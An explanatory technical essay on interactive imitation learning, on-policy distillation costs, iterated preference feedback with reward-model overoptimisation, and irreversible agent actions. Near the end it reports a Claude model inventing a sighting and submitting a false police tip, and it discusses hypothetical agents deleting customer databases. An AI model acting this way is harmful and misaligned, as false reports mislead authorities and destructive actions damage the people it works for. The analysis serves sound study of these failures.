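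### How many labels does the theory require?

In their 2022 paper, Li and Zhang count labels and rounds separately. When the student may be unable to represent the expert, one of their algorithms needs on the order of 1/ε² labels and 1/ε² rounds to bring the average regret down to ε. Another needs the same order of labels but only on the order of 1/ε rounds. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, both need 10,000 labels, but the first takes 10,000 rounds and the second takes 100. Fewer rounds matter most when the experts are human, because they can label a hundred states in parallel each time training pauses.

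STAGGER is a version of DAgger that labels one state per rollout. Li and Zhang (2024) prove in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* that the number of labels it needs grows only as 1/ε when the expert is deterministic and belongs to the student's policy class.

1. Give every candidate policy in the class Π the same weight.
2. Run a mixture of the candidates, drawing one at each step according to the weights.
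3. Pick one state at random from the rollout and ask the expert for the right action there.
4. Multiply each candidate's weight by the probability it gave to that action, and repeat.

After N labels, the learner picks one of its N mixtures at random and uses it for the whole rollout. With probability at least 1 − δ,

loss of reward ≤ μH ( ln|Π| + 2 ln(1/δ) ) / N

The main term comes from scoring each expert answer by −ln of the probability that the mixture gave it. The expert is one of the candidates and always predicts its own answers, so the scores add up to at most ln|Π|, however many labels there are. The mixture's chance of disagreeing with the expert on each label is at most that label's score, so its average over N labels is at most ln|Π|/N. Multiplying by μH, as in the interactive bound, gives the main term.

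### Why does it matter whether we count states or rollouts?

Foster and colleagues proved that interaction can't beat offline imitation in general, but they measured data in complete rollouts, each containing H labels. With N labels, an offline learner gets N/H rollouts, so its loss is of order RH ln|Π|/N. STAGGER's loss is of order μH ln|Π|/N, which is smaller by a factor of R/μ.

The earlier example of a rare type of prompt, which makes up one prompt in n, shows where the difference comes from. With n fully labelled rollouts, the learner had a 37% chance of never seeing it. STAGGER spends the same nH labels on nH different prompts, which cuts that chance to about e^(−H). (In this example, an offline learner could do as well by collecting only the first step of each demonstration, but on most tasks that would leave the later steps unlabelled.)

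The saving in labels therefore requires H times as many rollouts. Li and Zhang assume that running the student takes negligible time and compute, which is a poor approximation for an agent that has to compile and test a program in every rollout.

An interactive label may also cost more than one step of an offline demonstration, by a factor C. STAGGER has the better guarantee per unit of cost when C is well below R/μ. If a language model's only reward is 1 for a correct answer and one wrong token can ruin the answer, R/μ = 1, and the theory gives no reason to pay for interactive labels. If no single mistake lowers the chance of success by more than five percentage points, R/μ is at least 20, and interactive labels could be worth several times the offline price.

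STAGGER matched or beat offline imitation with half as many labels on several of four simulated locomotion tasks, each 1,000 steps long. The savings were smaller on the easier tasks. The experts were small neural networks, and Li and Zhang leave language models to future work.

### Does it help to start with offline data?

WARM-STAGGER begins with n complete expert rollouts, discards every candidate that disagrees with them, and runs STAGGER on the rest. Up to constants, its loss is at most the smaller of

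R ln(|Π̃|/δ) / n  and  μH ln(|Π_off|/δ) / N

Here Π_off contains the remaining candidates, and Π̃ is a larger class that can use a different candidate at each step. In the worst case ln|Π̃| is H times ln|Π|, which would bring back the dependence on length that Foster and colleagues removed. Li and Zhang conjecture that a better proof would avoid that dependence.

The bound guarantees only that the combination is not much worse than either source alone, but on some problems it is far better. In the worked example, an agent travels along a cliff.

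| Where the agent is | After the expert's action | After a wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| Cliff edge (200 states) | stays on the edge, or moves to the slope 8% of the time | falls and never recovers |
| Safe slope (1,000 states) | returns to the edge | goes to the rest area |
| Rest area (1 state) | gets out | stays there |

The expert never enters the rest area, so offline data has no examples of leaving it. An offline learner has to learn nearly the whole slope to avoid getting trapped there. STAGGER's early policies fall off the cliff before they collect much data near the edge. WARM-STAGGER first learns how to act near the edge from demonstrations. When its policy then leaves the slope and enters the rest area, the expert labels the correct actions there.

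For problems of this form with S states and H steps, Li and Zhang prove that offline imitation can still lose a constant fraction of the reward after a number of rollouts proportional to S. STAGGER can lose as much after a number of interactive labels proportional to HS. WARM-STAGGER matches the expert with about S/H offline rollouts and a constant number of interactive labels. With 1,202 states and 100 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, WARM-STAGGER needs 12 demonstrations of 100 steps each and a few interactive labels, while either offline or interactive labels alone would require more than 120,000. Their simulation showed the same pattern, though 200 offline labels were too few to cover the edge, so the agent still had to explore it.

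Language-model developers use the same order when they run SFT before OPD. The example gives them a reason to do so even without reverse KL, since a student that fails early never reaches the states where the teacher's advice would be most useful.

### What does a model teacher cost?

A model teacher can label a finished rollout in one pass because all the tokens are already there. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) estimates that generating text with a cache takes about as many arithmetic operations as scoring text of the same length, but takes longer because the model must produce tokens one at a time.

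Suppose an agent's rollout has 50 turns of 1,000 tokens each, 200 written by the student and 800 returned by the environment. The teacher can score the rollout by processing its 50,000 tokens once. To write its own action at every turn, the teacher also has to generate about 10,000 tokens. Without a cache, it would have to reprocess the history each time, about 1.2 million tokens in total. Value labels take far more work. If the teacher finishes the task once from each of the 50 turns, it has to take 1,275 turns in a live environment.

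Scoring usually takes up a small part of an OPD step. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (*When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, 2026) timed an 8-billion-parameter teacher with students of three sizes. Scoring the sampled tokens took 2.6 to 3.1 seconds per step. Returning the teacher's 16 most probable tokens at every prefix took 4.5 to 5.9 seconds, still only 6–10% of the step, because the student's generation took most of the time. In their method, the richer labels made the whole step at most 6.8% slower. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) likewise found that the extra teacher pass had little effect compared with rollout length.

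Thinking Machines Lab compared the compute needed to raise a student from 60% to 70% on AIME 2024. OPD took about 1.7 × 10^20 operations for the student and teacher combined. More SFT would have taken an estimated 1.5 × 10^21 for the student alone, nine times as many, or 4.9 × 10^21 if the teacher also had to write the solutions, about 30 times as many. Because scoring runs well in parallel, they estimated that the ninefold reduction would be closer to 18-fold in GPU hours.

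These ratios are extrapolated, because nobody ran the larger SFT stage. They also leave out the SFT that both routes start from, which took about 1.2 × 10^21 operations including the teacher's text generation, seven times as many as the OPD that followed. Adding it to both routes lowers the reduction in compute from 30-fold to about 4.4-fold.

Later measurements show how much depends on what the accounts include:

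- In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026), OPD with several teachers took 383 and 416 GPU hours in two setups, 15 and 23 times as much as SFT. These are costs of full training runs, not of reaching a given score, and they exclude the writing of the SFT data.
- That writing can be expensive. In *Compress-Distill* (2026), teacher answers to 345,383 questions took about 348 GPU hours, more than the 281 hours spent training all 55 students on them.
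- The teacher itself may cost more than everything else. *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports about 1,243 GPU hours for creating a teacher and 57 for distilling it into a student.

SFT is therefore cheapest when many students share one set of answers, and OPD is cheapest when a good teacher already exists and a decent student needs only a short training run.

### What would human labels cost?

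Ross and colleagues needed about 15,000 labels to train their kart-driving model. At one second each, that is about four hours of steering. Correcting a software agent is slower because the person has to understand the agent's history first.

Suppose rollouts last 50 turns, reading a turn takes 15 seconds, and writing the right command takes a minute. Suppose also that the developer pays $40 an hour. These figures are assumptions chosen for illustration, and real tasks could easily take several times as long. With five rounds of 200 rollouts and a label on every turn, the total is

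5 rounds × 200 rollouts × 50 labels × 1.25 minutes = 62,500 minutes

or 1,042 hours, at a cost of about $42,000. Labelling fewer turns saves less than one might expect, because the person still has to read what came before them.

| Turns labelled in each rollout | Minutes per label | Total hours | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 1.25 | 1,042 | $41,700 |
| 5 at random | 3.1 | 260 | $10,400 |
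| 1 at random, as in STAGGER | 7.4 | 123 | $4,900 |
| The first 5 | 1.25 | 104 | $4,200 |

If a person writing an offline demonstration also needs 1.25 minutes per turn, STAGGER's labels have a price ratio C of about 6. At that ratio, they are worth buying only if μ is well below a sixth of the total reward. Li and Zhang note that a short stretch of corrections may cost less than separate labels for the same states. In this example, a person who takes over for five turns reads the earlier history only once.

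The DAgger theorem would require many more rounds, about μH. With μ = 1, that is 50 rounds, and fully labelling 200 rollouts in each takes 10,400 hours and costs $417,000. With μ = 0.2, it is 10 rounds and 2,080 hours. If the developer instead fixes the total number of rollouts, extra rounds add no labelling time, but the labellers have to wait for the model to retrain between batches.

Human relabeling is impractical if every token needs a label, rather than every turn. For 1,000-token answers and μ = 1, the theorem's finite-sample version requires about a million rollouts, or a billion labels. At one second per label, that is about 140 years of full-time work. Developers who use human feedback therefore ask for judgements that take less work, such as which of two complete outputs is better.

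### Asking only when the teacher is uncertain

Robotics researchers have long tried to reduce the number of expert interventions. In HG-DAgger (2019), a human expert decides when to take over. EnsembleDAgger (2019) uses uncertainty to guide the decision, and ThriftyDAgger (2021) sets the threshold for taking over to fit a limit on interventions.

*UOPD* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to language-model agents. The student proposes an action at each turn, and the teacher scores it. If the teacher gives the action an unusually low probability, it writes a replacement, which the environment executes and the student learns to imitate. Otherwise, the environment executes the student's action, which receives the usual OPD score. The threshold for replacement adapts so that the teacher replaces about 30% of actions early in training and 5% later.

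A test without any training suggests that it matters which turn the teacher acts on. In ALFWorld, a simulator of household tasks, the student succeeded about 14% of the time alone. One teacher action at a random turn raised this to 16%, and one at a low-confidence turn raised it to 26%.

| Training of a 3-billion-parameter student | ALFWorld, unseen tasks | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| OPD | 85.3% | 66.9% |
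| UOPD with random interventions | 83.8% | 64.6% |
| UOPD | 88.8% | 69.3% |

UOPD took 11.5% longer to train than OPD on ALFWorld and 14.7% longer on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The teacher writes fewer actions than in a method that replaces every action, but it still has to score every proposal. A human teacher would therefore have to read almost as much as with that method.

If the teacher's replacements improve the expected return by at least γ on average, the accompanying theorem guarantees that the assisted rollouts beat the student's own by at least γ times the expected number of interventions. This guarantee covers the student and teacher acting together, whereas DAgger's covers the student alone. Even at a 5% intervention rate, about half of 14-turn rollouts contain a teacher action, so the student never trains purely on its own histories. The rule can also miss a mistake that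 the teacher finds plausible, which is a real risk once a prefix has failed.

### Labelling only the early steps

Labeling early turns takes people less time because there is little to read, and takes models less compute because rollouts can stop sooner. But the interactive bound adds up disagreements over all H steps. If the labels cover only the first 20 of 50 turns, the bound doesn't limit the student's mistakes in the other 30.

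The evidence on whether this matters is mixed. Zu and colleagues got better results with the first 20% of each rollout than with all of it. In *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) also found that limiting rollouts to about 4,000 tokens rather than 16,000 raised a 4-billion-parameter student's average on four contests from 44.9% to 52.5%. But when they trained on only the first quarter of each stored rollout, using the same total number of training tokens, the student learned more slowly and ended less accurate. Unlike a length limit, which leaves the shorter solutions whole, keeping only the first quarter removes the ending of every solution.

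### Reusing old rollouts

Another way to reduce computation is to stop collecting new prefixes. In Zhao and colleagues' Semi-OPD, the untrained student writes all its rollouts at the start, the teacher scores them once, and training reuses them throughout. Semi-OPD beat OPD over the course of training for 14 of 17 pairs of models and was up to 11.4 times faster. It did best when the student and teacher initially agreed least about which tokens were likely, and worse than OPD when the student was a base model whose first rollouts were poor.

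In DAgger's terms, Semi-OPD labels the learner's states in a single round. The trained student may reach new, unlabelled states, so a low loss on the stored rollouts doesn't bound how much the student will disagree with the teacher when it is used. The results suggest that this is often a smaller problem than the poor teacher scores on the rollouts that OPD produces later in training.

If the student is an agent, generating the rollouts to store still requires an environment. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReOPD, which avoids this by reusing the teacher's rollouts. These may already exist from the teacher's RL training.

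1. Take a stored teacher rollout and choose a turn t, with probability proportional to 0.6^t.
2. Show the student the history up to that turn, including the environment's recorded replies.
3. Let the student write its own action for that turn, and have the teacher score every token.
4. Update the student without executing the action.

ReOPD training makes no tool calls and is at least four times faster per rollout than OPD, or more than twice as fast if the teacher has to produce the stored rollouts first. The OPD runs needed 32 parallel processes for Python or 80 GB of GPU memory for a search index. On mathematics with Python, ReOPD raised the average score in all four pairings of teacher and student, by 0.3 to 2.7 points. On search tasks, it scored within 0.1 points of OPD.

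ReOPD gives up the feature that defines interactive imitation, since the student never sees the consequences of its own earlier turns. Liao and colleagues bound the resulting error at turn t by

2B × TV(student's histories, training histories) + average error in the teacher's advice

where B is the largest possible loss at a turn. OPD makes the first term zero but may increase the second, because the teacher has to judge unfamiliar histories.

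Suppose the student and teacher can be sampled jointly so that they choose the same action 95% of the time at each turn. By turn 10, the total variation distance between their histories may be as large as 1 − 0.95^9, or about 0.37. If the loss can't exceed 1, the first term of the bound alone can reach 0.74, so the bound is weak that late in a rollout.

The sampling rule keeps most of the training away from such turns. In long rollouts, about 40% of the samples come from the first turn, where the history is only the task and the mismatch is zero. Another 38% come from the next two turns, and only 0.4% from the tenth. ReOPD therefore uses the fewest resources and is safest on tasks where an agent succeeds or fails early. It gives the student little training in recovering from a mistake made nine turns earlier.

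## Does iterated human feedback inherit the guarantee?

In iterated human feedback, people compare the model's outputs instead of correcting them. As in DAgger, the outputs in each round come from the current model. The loop in the textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also adds new comparisons to all the earlier ones before refitting the reward model, as DAgger does with new labels.

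A DAgger expert names the right action even if the learner would never have tried it, while a rater only judges what the model wrote. The language model also trains on the scores of a reward model, which has errors of its own, rather than on the ratings themselves.

Part of DAgger's argument still applies if we treat the reward model as the online learner. In each round, RL optimises the language model against the current reward model, raters compare the new outputs, and the reward model's error on those comparisons is its loss for the round. If the refitting procedure is no-regret and some reward model in the class predicts the raters' choices well, the average loss over many rounds becomes small. In at least one round, then, the reward model is accurate on the outputs of the language model that RL trained against it.

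For DAgger that would be enough, because its bound contains only errors in the learner's own states. Preference feedback needs another term.

### The three-term inequality

Let r*(x, y) be the true reward of output y for prompt x, and r̂(x, y) the reward model's score. Write J(π) for the average true reward of a policy π and Ĵ(π) for its average score. To compare the trained model π̂ with some other policy π_c, we add and subtract the two scores:

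J(π_c) − J(π̂) = [J(π_c) − Ĵ(π_c)] + [Ĵ(π_c) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The middle bracket is at most ε_opt, the amount by which RL falls short of the highest possible score. Therefore

J(π_c) − J(π̂) ≤ E over π_c of (r* − r̂) + ε_opt + E over π̂ of (r̂ − r*)

The first term is how much the reward model underrates the comparison policy's outputs, and the last is how much it overrates the trained model's. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves the version with ε_opt = 0. The inequality also holds if J and Ĵ both include a penalty for drifting from the starting model, since the penalty cancels in the first and last brackets.

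Suppose the reward model underrates the comparison policy's outputs by 0.3 points on average and overrates the trained model's by 0.8, and RL stops 0.1 points short of the optimum under the reward model. The trained model is then at most 1.2 points worse than the comparison policy. Fresh labels on current outputs can bring the overrating close to zero, but they may not reduce the underrating of the comparison policy.

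The last term is usually positive. Even if the reward model's errors average to zero on ordinary outputs, RL favours outputs with high scores, including many that the reward model overrates. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), when developers keep optimising against a fixed reward model, usually the score keeps rising while the true reward rises for a while and then often falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

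Comparisons reveal only differences in reward. If a reward model adds 3 points to every answer to one prompt, it still predicts the same choices. The extra points cancel in the inequality, because they lower the first term by 3 and raise the last by 3. That leaves the reward model's error about the difference in reward between an output of π_c and an output of π̂.

This also means that comparing the current model's outputs only with each other may not be enough. The reward model can get every difference among them right and still be wrong about how they compare with the outputs of π_c.

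### A better answer that nobody sampled

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers.

| Answer | True reward | Reward model's score | Current model's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | about 50% |
| B | 2 | 2 | about 50% |
| C | 4 | 1.5 | 0.01% |

Raters see A and B many times and prefer B in 73% of the comparisons, as the scores predict. A thousand comparisons contain 2,000 answers, and there is an 82% chance that none of them is C, in which case C's score of 1.5 is only a guess.

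RL moves the model towards B, and in the next round raters compare B with B. The reward model is now exactly right about everything the model writes, and the optimisation error is zero, but the model earns 2 when it could earn 4. The inequality allows this gap, because the first term is 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, and more rounds won't close it.

If the reward model had instead given C a score of 5 when its true reward was −3, RL would have favoured C, and raters would have seen and rejected it. The loop therefore tends to correct overrated answers but not underrated ones. In the original case, where C was underrated, a DAgger expert would have written C.

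Some researchers try to fix this by making the model explore. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) points out that ordinary sampling relies passively on the model's randomness, and *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) argues that efficient learning requires active exploration. The textbook's method, VPO, changes how the reward model is fitted. Among reward models that explain the comparisons about equally well, it favours those under which some policy could score highly. In the example, this raises C's score, so RL makes the model more likely to try it. A real prompt has an enormous number of unrated answers, most of them bad, so the method's success depends on which of them the reward model scores highly.

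Another remedy is to have raters write some of the replies. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger over 15 model versions. Annotators compared replies and rewrote some of the poor ones, which gave the developers correction labels in DAgger's sense. Some of the replies they compared came from a pool of other models or from prompts that asked for a rewrite, so the data wasn't limited to what the current model would say.

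### How much data does poor coverage cost?

The coverage coefficient C, used earlier for students and teachers, also applies to comparison data, where it is the largest ratio of a policy's probability of giving an output to the data source's probability of giving it. In the example, if π_c always writes answer C, the ratio is 10,000.

Song and colleagues show that if the reward model's mean squared error on reward differences is ε for pairs from the data source, the loss of reward is at most of order C√ε. With ε = 0.0001, C√ε is 0.1 when the ratio C is 10 and 100 when C is 10,000.

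They use this to compare RL with direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. For DPO, the data has to cover every policy the model could become. For RL with a bounded reward model, it only has to cover policies within a certain KL of the starting model, because the drift penalty is computed on the model's own outputs. This condition is weaker but can still be hard to meet. If scores lie between −1 and 1 and the penalty has weight 0.05, the ratio can be as large as e^40.

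The counterexample for DPO has three possible answers, but the starting model writes only two of them. Suppose DPO makes the probabilities of both too low, by an amount equivalent to a reward error of 0.01. With a penalty weight of 0.05, their total probability falls to e^(−0.2), or 82%, and the other 18% goes to the third answer, which nobody has rated. Comparing the first two answers can't reveal this error because it is the same for both.

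Song and colleagues' method adds a drift penalty to DPO and computes it on fresh, unlabelled outputs from the model. On a summarisation task, the win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter model rose from 44.4% to 50.5%, and its KL from the starting model fell from 69 to 49 nats. Some of the benefit of using the model's own outputs therefore doesn't require new ratings.

When raters do label new outputs, coverage can improve from round to round. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove this for a simple class of models that can represent the target exactly. A large enough first batch moves the model towards the target, so its next outputs contain more of the good answers and the next batch is more informative. To get within ε of the target's parameters, repeated DPO needs a total number of comparisons of order

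max( W²/ε², C ln(W/ε) )

where W limits the size of the parameters and C is now a related measure of coverage. Any learner that uses only comparisons from the starting model needs at least the order of C/ε² on some problems. With C = 10,000, W = 5 and ε = 0.1, the two formulas give about 39,000 and a million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

Both learners need at least about C comparisons to get started, so the model has to write good answers occasionally before the loop can make progress. In the theory from *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026), the reward model only reweights the answers of a fixed base model, so no number of rounds can produce an answer the base model never writes.

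### What does a comparison of two continuations measure?

Suppose two rollouts share a prefix, then take different actions, and the current model finishes both. Each rollout's reward is an unbiased estimate of its action's value, meaning the expected reward if the current model continues after that action. The difference between the two rewards is therefore an unbiased estimate of the difference in value.

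AggreVaTe's labels are also values, but they assume the expert finishes the rollout. For example, a coding agent might choose between rewriting a parser and patching the one case that fails. Each option's label would then reflect how well the task turns out if the agent takes that option and the expert does the rest.

| Action | Chance of success if the expert finishes | Chance of success if the current model finishes |
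|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the parser | 90% | 20% |
| Patch the failing case | 60% | 50% |

AggreVaTe would teach the agent to start a rewrite that it can't finish, whereas comparisons of the agent's own rollouts would teach it to patch. But those comparisons give it no reason to attempt a rewrite, even if it could soon learn to finish one. Ross and Bagnell mention an older algorithm, SEARN, that also uses the current policy's own continuations, so preference feedback resembles SEARN more than AggreVaTe in this respect.

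A rater's pick also contains less information than the difference in reward. Suppose one action always earns a reward of 1, while another earns 0 in 70% of rollouts and 4 in the rest, an average of 1.2. Under the usual rule for turning rewards into choices, raters who see one rollout of each prefer the first action 53% of the time, although its average reward is lower. A reward model fitted to complete outputs can avoid this error, because developers can average its scores over many rollouts.

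*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) introduces REFUEL, a training method based on this idea. Developers had often trained chat models on the last reply of stored conversations, in which another model had written the earlier replies. In use, the trained model continues from its own earlier replies, which causes covariate shift across turns.

1. The current model talks with a simulated user up to a random turn.
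2. It writes two alternative replies and continues the conversation from each.
3. A reward model scores both complete conversations.
4. The update makes the change in the two replies' relative log-probability match the difference in scores.

The fairest test of how conversation histories affect the results compares REFUEL with a baseline that uses the same kind of update at every turn but starts from stored conversations. The table shows how often GPT-4 rated each model above the original 8-billion-parameter model in 500 test conversations.

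| Histories used in training | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored conversations | 58.3% | 53.2% | 53.8% | 51.0% | 54.6% |
| The model's own (REFUEL) | 55.2% | 53.4% | 58.8% | 57.2% | 58.6% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so no single column is conclusive. Across the columns, though, REFUEL is behind on the first turn, about level on the second and ahead from the third on. This is roughly the pattern covariate shift would produce, since the first turn has no earlier replies that could differ from those in training.

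REFUEL's guarantee, like DAgger's, applies to the best policy in the sequence, with an error bound that grows linearly with the number of turns. Unlike DAgger's, it holds only against policies whose conversations and replies the current model also produces with reasonable probability. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) studies a version of the problem closer to how companies update deployed products. Its simulated developers log 400 negotiations in each of four rounds and train only on the logs.

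### Is repeated collection better than one round?

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the most direct test. They simulated the raters with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, which let them measure the "true" reward exactly. They trained a 410-million-parameter language model against a much smaller learned reward model. In each of four rounds, the simulated rater compared pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a new reward model. In the main comparison, RL restarted from the original language model each round.

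With one round of comparisons, the true reward fell below zero once the KL from the starting model passed about 200 nats. After four rounds it stayed positive even at high KL. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

Four rounds also use four times as many comparisons, and no single-round run used 4,000. But the researchers varied which comparisons the reward model trained on, which helps separate the effect of more rounds from the effect of more comparisons.

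| Training data for the fourth reward model | Number of comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Newest batch only | 1,000 | clearly better than after one round |
| A sample from all four batches | 1,000 | slightly better than the newest batch |
| All four batches | 4,000 | best, especially between 50 and 200 nats |

The first row shows the value of fresh outputs, because its reward model had no more training data than the one in the first round. The difference between the last two rows comes from the amount of data. Keeping all past comparisons, as DAgger does, therefore helped mostly by giving the reward model more data, and less by mixing old outputs with new ones.

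Starting each round of RL from the latest model instead of the original made early overoptimisation hard to undo. In one such setup, the average true reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the outputs. If a model always gives nearly the same answer, raters have little to compare, as with B against B in the example above.

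They also ask whether the loop converges. A reward model is stable if retraining it on the outputs it leads to would produce the same reward model. Repeated retraining converges to a stable reward model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the outputs. RL often violates the last condition. Stability wouldn't guarantee quality either, because the reward model that misses answer C is stable.

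Kim and colleagues compared repeated and one-off data collection on a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, again using a reward model to rate outputs. Before training, the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general chat, was 32.0%. Three rounds of DPO on fresh outputs raised it to 39.8%, then 43.2%, then 45.4%, while three passes over a fixed dataset raised it to 41.3%. The repeated method also received new labels in every round, so fresh outputs may not explain the whole difference.

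In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the same comparisons for an online and an offline method. The online method used them to train a preference model, which then labelled the current model's outputs. It still did better than the offline method at equal KL on all four datasets, though both eventually overoptimised. With no new ratings, the gain probably came from the middle term of the inequality, because training on current outputs is a better way to optimise a given preference model.

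Tang and colleagues also tested whether wider data coverage explained the gap and found that it did not convincingly explain it. Offline training worked better when the data came from a model close to the one in training. The offline models were better at telling which of two answers people preferred, yet they wrote worse answers. Coverage is therefore a valid theoretical reason to collect fresh outputs, but it may not be the main reason they helped in this experiment.

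Unlike these three experiments, Meta's used people to rate the new outputs. After each release, the developers gathered new conversations, had annotators compare replies, and trained new reward models before updating the chat model. Seven of Meta's eight publicly released models increased user engagement over the baseline in week-long randomised tests. But image generation also contributed to engagement, and the training combined several methods, so these results don't show how much the repeated comparisons helped.

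### What does repetition do to the raters' errors?

If raters make random mistakes, more comparisons average them out. Suppose one answer is 2 points better than another, so that careful raters prefer it 88% of the time, but raters press the wrong button in 20% of comparisons. They then choose the better answer 73% of the time, and the reward model's estimated lead shrinks to about 1 point, but the order is still right. For closely matched answers, this error rate means it takes about 2.8 times as many comparisons to establish the order with the same confidence.

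Inconsistent preferences are harder to handle. Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce these choices. If the developer fits scores to only the newest batch, they depend on which answers the current model writes, and the model may move from one answer to the next indefinitely. If the developer fits them to all past comparisons, the three answers get roughly equal scores once each pair has been compared about equally often.

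Comparisons from earlier rounds are useful only if the raters' standards stay the same. DAgger assumes a fixed expert, but a company may hire new annotators or change its instructions between rounds. Nie and colleagues report that their questions to annotators changed as the models gained abilities and showed new faults, although two core questions stayed the same.

More rounds don't remove a bias that the raters share. If h is the reward that raters actually apply and r* is what the developer wants, fresh labels bring r̂ closer to h. The inequality then gains an extra term,

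E over π_c of (r* − h) + E over π̂ of (h − r*)

which no number of labels from the same raters will shrink. Kim and colleagues note that the loop converges to the preferences of whoever gives the feedback. A more accurate reward model may even make things worse, because it gives RL a clearer view of the bias. Raters who are misled by the output itself are an extreme case.

Repetition can also amplify a bias, depending on which model the drift penalty is measured from. Suppose a confident answer and a cautious one are equally good and equally likely at first, but raters give the confident one an extra 0.5 points. With a penalty of weight 1 for drifting from the original model, the confident answer's share rises to 62% and stays there in later rounds. If each round instead penalises only drift from the previous round's model, the bonus accumulates, and the share is 62% after the first round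 and 92% after the fifth.

Kim and colleagues proved that REBEL, an earlier method that penalises drift in this second way, eventually puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. In their experiment, REBEL's win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth, while a corrected version kept improving and reached 44.1%. REBEL's decline is small enough to be noise, but the concentration on one answer follows from its update rule.

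Meta's developers tried to keep superficial preferences out of the data by discarding pairs of replies that differed too much in length or number of emoji. They also evaluated new models with a second type of reward model that RL had not optimised against. Both reward models were trained on data from the same annotators, however, so neither could reveal a bias that the annotators shared. The tests on real users were a more independent check, but they measured engagement, which can rise even when a model is no more useful to those users.

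## Is there a correction label after an irreversible action?

Suppose a software agent is freeing up space on a server and runs a command that deletes the only copy of a customer database. An expert can label the state just before the command with "don't run it, list the files first", and the state just after with the least bad continuation, perhaps to stop and tell the customer. Only the first label can prevent the loss. DAgger collects both because its expert labels every state in the rollout, including the one where the student chose the command.

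In the interactive bound, μ is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over right after it. Here the action is irreversible and the expert can recover almost none of the reward, so μ is close to R, the total reward.

### Labels before and after the damage

Suppose an agent works for 50 turns. On each turn it has a 1% chance of deleting data that nobody can restore, and it otherwise does the task perfectly. The chance of a deletion during a run is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%.

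Suppose the student trains on the expert's labels for states after a deletion until it matches the expert exactly, so that it stops work, reports the loss and touches nothing else. The failure rate is still 39%, because this training doesn't change what the student does before the deletion. If labels for states before the deletion cut the risk to 0.1% per turn, the failure rate falls to 4.9%.

Labels from after the deletion still have some use, since they can teach the model to report it promptly, which can limit further harm. But if every run continues for all 50 turns, an average of 10.5 turns per run come after a deletion. If a developer labels every turn, about a fifth of the labels are for states where the task has already failed.

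Plain text has few irreversible steps, because a writer can retract any earlier line. Training can make a teacher model better at recovering from a student's errors, but it can't teach the model to restore a file the student has permanently deleted.

A model can run out of tokens before it finishes correcting a mistake, though. Under Qwen3's limit of 38,912 tokens, a model that finds its mistake at token 38,000 has about 900 tokens left to redo the work. Submitting a final answer and showing a reader a password are also irreversible. Both happen when text leaves the model, so they are more like an agent's actions than steps of reasoning.

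### Does one dangerous command make the bound useless?

μ is a maximum over all available actions, so almost any agent with permission to delete important files has μ close to R, even if it never deletes them.

The performance difference lemma, which Ross and colleagues use in their proof, keeps the actual costs:

J(π) − J(π*) = Σ_t E over s ~ d_t(π) of [ Q*(s, π) − Q*(s, π*) ]

where d_t(π) is the distribution of states the student reaches at step t. If μ_avg is the average cost of a disagreement in those states, the right-hand side equals μ_avg × Hε.

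For example, suppose a student disagrees with the expert on 10% of its 50 turns, or five times per run. One disagreement in 500 is a deletion that loses the whole reward of 1, and each of the others reduces the reward by 0.01. The worst-case bound is 1 × 5 = 5, which is useless because the student can't lose more than 1. The average loss per disagreement is about 0.012, so the actual loss averages about 0.06 per run. In the earlier example, where every disagreement was a deletion, averaging makes no difference.

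The averaged form is harder to use because a developer has to know how often the rare event happens. This student deletes data in about 1% of runs, so there is a 37% chance that 100 test runs contain no deletion. The developer would need about 300 runs without a deletion to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%.

### The student has to act first

DAgger finds the states that need labels by letting the student reach them. At the 39% failure rate, 1,000 training runs would destroy about 395 databases if the student didn't improve. DAgger's theorem bounds the loss of the trained policy but not the damage done during training.

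Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) point out in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that earlier theory assumes an environment that restarts. A driving agent meets this assumption only if it gets a new car after every crash.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes mistakes on real systems, including a case where a Claude model submitted a sensitive form on a website. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model was Claude Haiku 4.5 and that its task on July 18 was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". One page concerned an unsolved homicide and had a police tip form. The model invented a sighting and submitted it.

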